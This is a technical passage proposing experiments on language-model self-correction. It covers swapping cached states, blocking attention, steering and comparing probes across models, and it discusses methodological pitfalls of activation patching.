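The rates in this table are invented. They give the percentage of cases in which a model starts a revision.

| Visible answer | State comes from | Stored only | Fresh only | Request only | Stored and fresh add up | Stored signal starts a fresh check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 5 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong answer | 60 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
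| Wrong | Right answer | 5 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

If the model uses only a stored evaluation, the rate follows the state, and if it evaluates only afresh, the rate follows the text. Three numbers summarise the mixtures. Write r with two letters, the first for the visible answer and the second for the state, so that r(RW) is the rate for a right answer with a state from a wrong one:

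effect of state = ½ [r(RW) − r(RR) + r(WW) − r(WR)]

effect of text = ½ [r(WR) − r(RR) + r(WW) − r(RW)]

interaction = [r(WW) − r(WR)] − [r(RW) − r(RR)]

If the effects of the two evaluations add, the state contributes 15 points, the text contributes 40, and the interaction is zero. If a stored signal starts a fresh check, the interaction is 55 points, because the model rejects the answer only when the state prompts a check and the text fails that check. In the second row, such a model would recheck "Canberra" more often and then confirm it, so the experimenter should also count rechecks. If either evaluation were enough for the model to reject the answer, the last three rows would all be 60 per cent and the interaction would be −55 points. The experimenter should also test for any interaction in log-odds, because a rise from 5 to 20 per cent is a much larger change on that scale than a rise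 from 45 to 60.

The "request only" column applies when a user asks for a revision. Real rates would probably be less even, because near-ties would cause more changes among wrong answers, which would look like an effect of the text. The experimenter can measure this by having the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer.

Swapping in the state from another question should affect whether the model starts a revision more than whether the revision succeeds, because that state supplies no information about Australia. However, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the state after an answer also represents whether the model can fix an error. If it does, and the model uses that information, swapping in states from errors the model can fix should lead to more successful revisions than swapping in states from errors it can't.

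### Swapping what a model stored with its answer

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used a similar swap to study where models say their answers come from. The model read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported whether it had used the document or its own knowledge. It answered "Paris" both after a document that said so and after one about snow melting on the hills, but it reported a different source in each case. The question and answer had the same wording in both runs, but their cached states differed because of the earlier document.

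The researchers first removed or replaced the document after the model had answered. In four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, this changed none of the reports of where the answer came from, although the models could quote the replacement. The researchers then kept the document and swapped the cached states of the question and answer between runs. Every report matched the run that supplied the states, in both directions, while swaps between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports. So the models relied on something they had stored while answering rather than working out the source again from the document. These results cover only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and report, and only one wording of the source question.

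The stored information was sometimes in the question rather than the answer. In Qwen3 32B, swapping the states of the question alone changed 14 per cent of the reports in one direction and 100 per cent in the other. If swapping the full stop has no effect on self-correction, the experimenter should swap larger spans before concluding that the model stores no evaluation.

Afendulev and colleagues also tested which part of the stored state mattered. They fitted a direction u that separated the two sources, copied in the donor's state, and then restored the original run's component along u. For the value vectors, with v_D from the donor and v_R from the original run:

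v = v_D − (v_D·u)u + (v_R·u)u

With the keys adjusted in a similar way, this reduced the share of changed reports from 100 per cent to 1.1 per cent in one model and 0 in another. Transferring only the components along the fitted directions changed 97.9 per cent of reports in the first model and 100 per cent in the second. In the crossed design, u would be a direction for the model's evaluation of an answer. If restoring the component along u stopped the revisions from following the donor, the donor's other content would be unlikely to explain why they had followed it.

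Their use of identical words suggests a second kind of donor. One run would begin with a document stating that Sydney is the capital, and the other with an irrelevant sentence. The experimenter would copy the state after "Sydney" from the first run into the second. Both runs contain the same name, so the name could not explain a drop in retractions. But the copied state would also carry information about the source, and the model might keep "Sydney" because it seemed to come from a document. Donors from other questions do not have this problem, so agreement between the two kinds of donor would be more convincing than either result alone.

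Whether a model reads a stored conclusion or works it out again may depend on how much it writes. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), researchers changed a field in a prompt and refreshed only that field's cached entries. The later tokens still held a conclusion based on the old value, and the model followed it unless some later computation read the field again. Whether the field was read again depended on chain of thought. The same model could therefore use a stored verdict when it answers in one word but evaluate its answer afresh when it reasons at length, so the crossed design should include both kinds of response.

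### Blocking attention to the answer or to the stored state

A companion test leaves the states unchanged but restricts which of them later tokens can attend to. In one condition, tokens after the full stop can attend to the full stop but not to the question or answer. In the other, they can attend to the question and answer but not to the full stop. Blocking the question and answer should prevent retractions that depend on a fresh evaluation, and blocking the full stop should prevent those that depend on a stored one. If either evaluation is enough to cause a retraction, preventing it will require blocking both.

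The attention block has to cover every later token because, in the experiments on stated confidence, information could reach the rating through the tokens in between. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) points out that blocking attention changes the model's computation, so a study needs controls that block other connections in the same layers. In this experiment, the control could block attention to an unrelated sentence of the same length.

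The model's state at the full stop may hold a copy of the answer as well as an evaluation of it. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) describes recent work in which later states kept information from an earlier passage after researchers edited or hid that passage. A model that cannot attend to "Sydney" might therefore still evaluate it afresh from the copy at the full stop. To check, the experimenter can ask the model to repeat its answer while attention to "Sydney" is blocked. If the output is "Sydney", the block has not removed the answer.

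The last token of the answer may already contain an evaluation, which the model could still read if only the full stop were blocked. Swapping the state at that token does not solve this, because the swap may replace the answer too. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), patching states from an invalid answer into GPT-OSS 20B often reversed its verdict. The effect was strong in early layers, where such a patch is much like replacing the words, and fairly strong in the later layers where probes could best tell valid from invalid reasoning. An effect confined to those later layers would be better evidence of a stored evaluation, provided the model could still repeat its original answer.

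### An error with a cause that the text does not show

For a second companion test, the experimenter steers a model into writing "Sydney" and stops steering at the full stop. The model then continues from two caches. One is the original, and the other comes from processing the same words again without steering. The measure is

Δ = log-odds of a retraction with the original cache − log-odds with the recomputed cache

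If only the words matter, Δ is zero. A positive value means the disturbance left something besides the words that makes a retraction more likely. A negative value could mean the disturbance still makes "Sydney" look right. McKenzie and colleagues kept steering while the model tried to recover, which probably hindered recovery. Ending the steering at the full stop avoids this. The altered states at the question and the answer could also affect a fresh evaluation, so a further condition should keep the original entries only at the full stop.

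Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, made this comparison for a different kind of decision. Models wrote short passages about two meaningless "zones", and the researchers steered them towards positive or negative feelings during one zone's passages. The models then chose a zone with steering off. In a stricter version, the models wrote every passage without steering, and the researchers steered only while processing the finished text to build the cache. The steering still reliably changed the choice in five of seven models, and random directions had much smaller effects. A change in the cache can therefore influence a later decision even when the text is the same.

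The effect was about as large when the passages described someone called Maya visiting, so the stored information seemed to concern the zone rather than the model's own visit. An experiment on self-correction could make the same comparison by attributing the answer to Maya instead of to the model.

Steering may also make the word "Wait" or "No" more likely without changing the model's evaluation. Berg and Kaiser tested for a similar bias by asking which zone the model would rather avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown it under the original question. For self-correction, the experimenter can ask both "Is the answer right?" and "Is the answer wrong?" A changed evaluation should make "yes" more likely for one question and less likely for the other, whereas a push towards "no" would make "yes" less likely for both. When the model continues freely, the experimenter can fix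 a neutral first word and judge whether the text that follows rejects the answer.

Unrelated questions are a weak check if their answers are obvious. In *Latent Introspection*, when the prompt included a document about how a model might be able to report changes to its cache, altering the cache raised the probability of such a report from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. Across the prompts tested, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. A model is also likely to be uncertain when asked about its own mistake, so the control questions should be ones on which it is equally unsure.

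### A second model that reads the same text

The third companion test checks whether a signal is specific to the model that corrects itself. Llama writes the answers, and Gemma reads them. The experimenter trains one probe on Llama's states at the full stop and another on Gemma's, both to predict when Llama will retract. If Gemma's states predict retractions as well as Llama's do, the signal is probably a judgement that any capable reader could make from the text, though Llama may still have stored and used it.

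The two models will often retract the same answers, which can hide a difference between the probes. The experimenter can address this as Ashuach and colleagues did for correctness, by testing the probes only on answers that just one of the two models retracts. The training set should still include all the answers, because a probe trained only on disagreements could succeed by predicting the second model's result and reversing it.

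The second model should also be about as capable as the first. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, a probe on the larger Phi-3.5 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.964 for a probe on Qwen3-0.6B's own states. The larger model may have been better at the logic, so its higher score does not show that the small model lacked a signal of its own.

Closely related models can use each other's caches. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that a base model scored 0 per cent on one test with its own cache, usually because it restated the question, and 91 per cent with a related model's cache. A similar swap could test what reasoning training changes. If a base model began to backtrack when it continued from a reasoning model's cache, training would have changed what the model stores. If the reasoning model still backtracked when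 it continued from the base model's cache, training would have changed how the model uses what it stores.

### Effects that the model does not normally produce

Patching can create a state unlike any the model produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of √2 times r from the centre. The paper calls such a change harmless if it has no effect on later layers and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Swapping in a whole natural state avoids mixing coordinates, but that state is still unusual next to a different question, so the experiment needs the swaps between two right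 answers or two wrong answers.

Patching along a single direction carries a further risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, worked out. Suppose a direction a has the value 4 after wrong answers and 0 after right ones, but no later layer reads it. Another direction b would make the model retract, but it has the same value after every answer. Neither causes natural retractions. Now patch a wrong answer's state into a right answer's run along the combined direction

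v = (a + b) / √2

The two states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = 2a + 2b. The model retracts because b has risen by 2, which makes v look like the error signal.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues apply Makelov and colleagues' test to a tiny network that copies its input, using the direction that plainly carries the signal. Patching in the state for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. Using only the part of the direction that the next layer can read changes it to 1.8, so the test would reject the right direction. Wu and colleagues also regard the original experiment on GPT-2 as a failure to find anything, because the suspect directions produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases.

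The reply shows that this test is unreliable, but the risk remains. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added inactive pathways to four language models and then searched for directions that changed the output. When the added pathways produced unusual activity in single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches along these optimised directions worked mainly through those pathways on a task about pronouns. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended on such activity, compared with about 30 per cent for one restricted search in Qwen2.5 7B. Patching along an optimised direction is therefore riskier than swapping whole states, so the swap should come first. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches to the main hidden state less prone to the problem than patches inside an MLP.

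An intervention can stay close to natural states and still work through an added pathway. On the pronoun task, the patches that did so tended to be closer to natural states than the others, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for the usual distance measures. Kumaran and colleagues checked that their interventions on stated confidence stayed within natural variation, which makes general disruption less likely but does not rule out an unusual pathway. Liu and Chen instead hold later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same output, and measure how much of the effect remains. This test identified the patches that used an added pathway with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when single neurons behaved unusually. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. For self-correction, the natural runs would be ones in which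 the model retracted an answer without any intervention.

Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, because other tokens may compensate for the changed one. Replacing the states at several tokens together reduces this risk. *When Every Choice Is Correct* also exchanges cached states in both directions, putting altered states into a normal run and normal states into an altered one. In a study of self-correction, the experimenter would put the state from a rejected answer into a run that keeps its answer, and the state from an endorsed answer into a run that retracts. If only the first exchange changes the outcome, the stored state can trigger a retraction, but the model can also retract without it.
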